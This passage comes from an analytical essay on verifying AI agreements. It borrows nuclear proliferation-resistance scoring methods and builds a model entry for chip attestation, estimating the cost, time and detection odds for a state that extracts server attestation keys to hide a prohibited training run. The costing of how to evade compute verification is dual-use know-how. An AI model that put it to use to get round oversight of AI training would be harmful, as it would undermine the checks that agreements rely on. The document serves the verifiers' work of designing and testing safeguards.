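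The National Research Council reviewed six methods of this kind, including the Forum's. It judged the usual measures, including cost, time, technical difficulty and detection probability, to be reasonable, and thought such methods could help to compare fuel cycles and show where safeguards would do the most good. But it found that officials had rarely used the methods to make policy, and that the methods had not revealed any proliferation problems officials didn't already know about. It advised against a new or larger research programme to develop them.

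Some of its criticisms are about how analysts had used the methods. They had collected expert opinions badly or without keeping records, and had left out uncertainty and sensitivity analyses. Other problems are harder to fix. Analysts were assessing plants that nobody would build for 20 or 30 years, in unknown countries, so their results soon went out of date. The committee also warned that scoring can look like an objective model while hiding how much the scores depend on the experts.

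Even a physical threshold can depend on opinion. The National Research Council gives the example of the radiation level needed to protect nuclear material from thieves. One standard sets the minimum at 100 rem per hour at a distance of one metre, while other experts prefer 500. Material that gives off 300 rem per hour at that distance would meet the first threshold but not the second.

Some criticisms apply to the Forum's method less than others do. A method from Texas A&M University combines 14 attributes into one number between 0 and 1 and mostly leaves out uncertainty. In the Forum's method, analysts keep the measures separate and are supposed to report their uncertainty. Keeping the measures separate doesn't improve the inputs, but it at least lets readers see which number the conclusion depends on.

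The committee did find officials in other fields who used similar tools, for example to decide which countries to work with on nuclear, chemical and biological security. Those officials had taken part in the analysis instead of just receiving the results. For an AI agreement, that would mean having negotiators help choose early on which violations, budgets and time limits to assess.

### A model entry for attestation

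An entry for an AI verification layer could use the same approach with fewer measures. The entry below covers attestation on current servers. The violation is a prohibited training run on 10,000 declared AI chips in 1,250 servers, with attestations that falsely report permitted work. Detection means the agency discovers the violation within a year of its start, with preparations counted as part of the violation.

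| Field | Entry | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Extract the attestation key from each server's main processor, as in TEE.fail | Which weakness to repair, and which other layers share it |
| Fixed cost | About $630,000 to develop the method, less for someone who copies the published research | Which evaders can attempt it |
| Marginal cost | About $1,600 per server, or $2 million in total | Whether the attack is affordable for a dangerously large run |
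| Time | Six months to develop, then 2,500 technician-days | How often to inspect servers or renew keys |
| Detection probability, evader spends nothing | 90% (range 70–99%) | Whether the layer is worth installing |
| Detection probability, evader spends $3 million | 12% (range 1–71%) | How much the other layers have to detect |
| False alarms | Not measured | Whether inspectors can follow up every alarm |
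| Date | December 2026, for review when someone publishes a new attack | When to test again |
| Evidence | Researchers have demonstrated key extraction. The labour costs are estimates, and the detection probabilities are assumptions | How far to rely on the entry, and what to test next |

The costs are an upper bound, since an insider might offer a cheaper route. They also exclude any special effort to hide the work on the servers. The 90% is an invented figure for an evader who leaves the attestations alone. The 12% comes from assuming that each time a technician opens one of the 1,250 servers, there is an independent 1 in 10,000 chance that someone notices and reports it. The total would be about 1% if that chance were 1 in 100,000, and about 71% if it were 1 in 1,000.

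The agency can use the time field to work out how changing the keys would make evasion harder. Ten technicians would need about 250 working days, or a year, to extract all the keys. If the agency could make every server use a new key every six months, the evader would need at least 20 technicians and would have to repeat the extraction every six months.

Suppose the evader is a state that would gain $100 billion from the run and lose $900 billion if caught. It breaks even at a detection probability of about 10%, so the layer just deters it at 12% but doesn't at 1%. The agency therefore can't rely on attestation alone, and the entry shows where better information would help. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision. With this evader, learning that the method cost $300,000 to develop instead of $630,000 wouldn't change the agency's decision, but learning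 how often people notice an opened server could.

The agency could also change that number instead of just measuring it. A tamper seal that revealed only one opening in 500 would raise the detection probability to about 92%, if each opening carried an independent risk of detection. The agency could check a rate of one in 500 with a few thousand trial openings, but that would be too few to check a rate of one in 10,000. If the evader learned to replace the seals without leaving a trace, the risks would no longer be independent, so the seal would need a separate entry.
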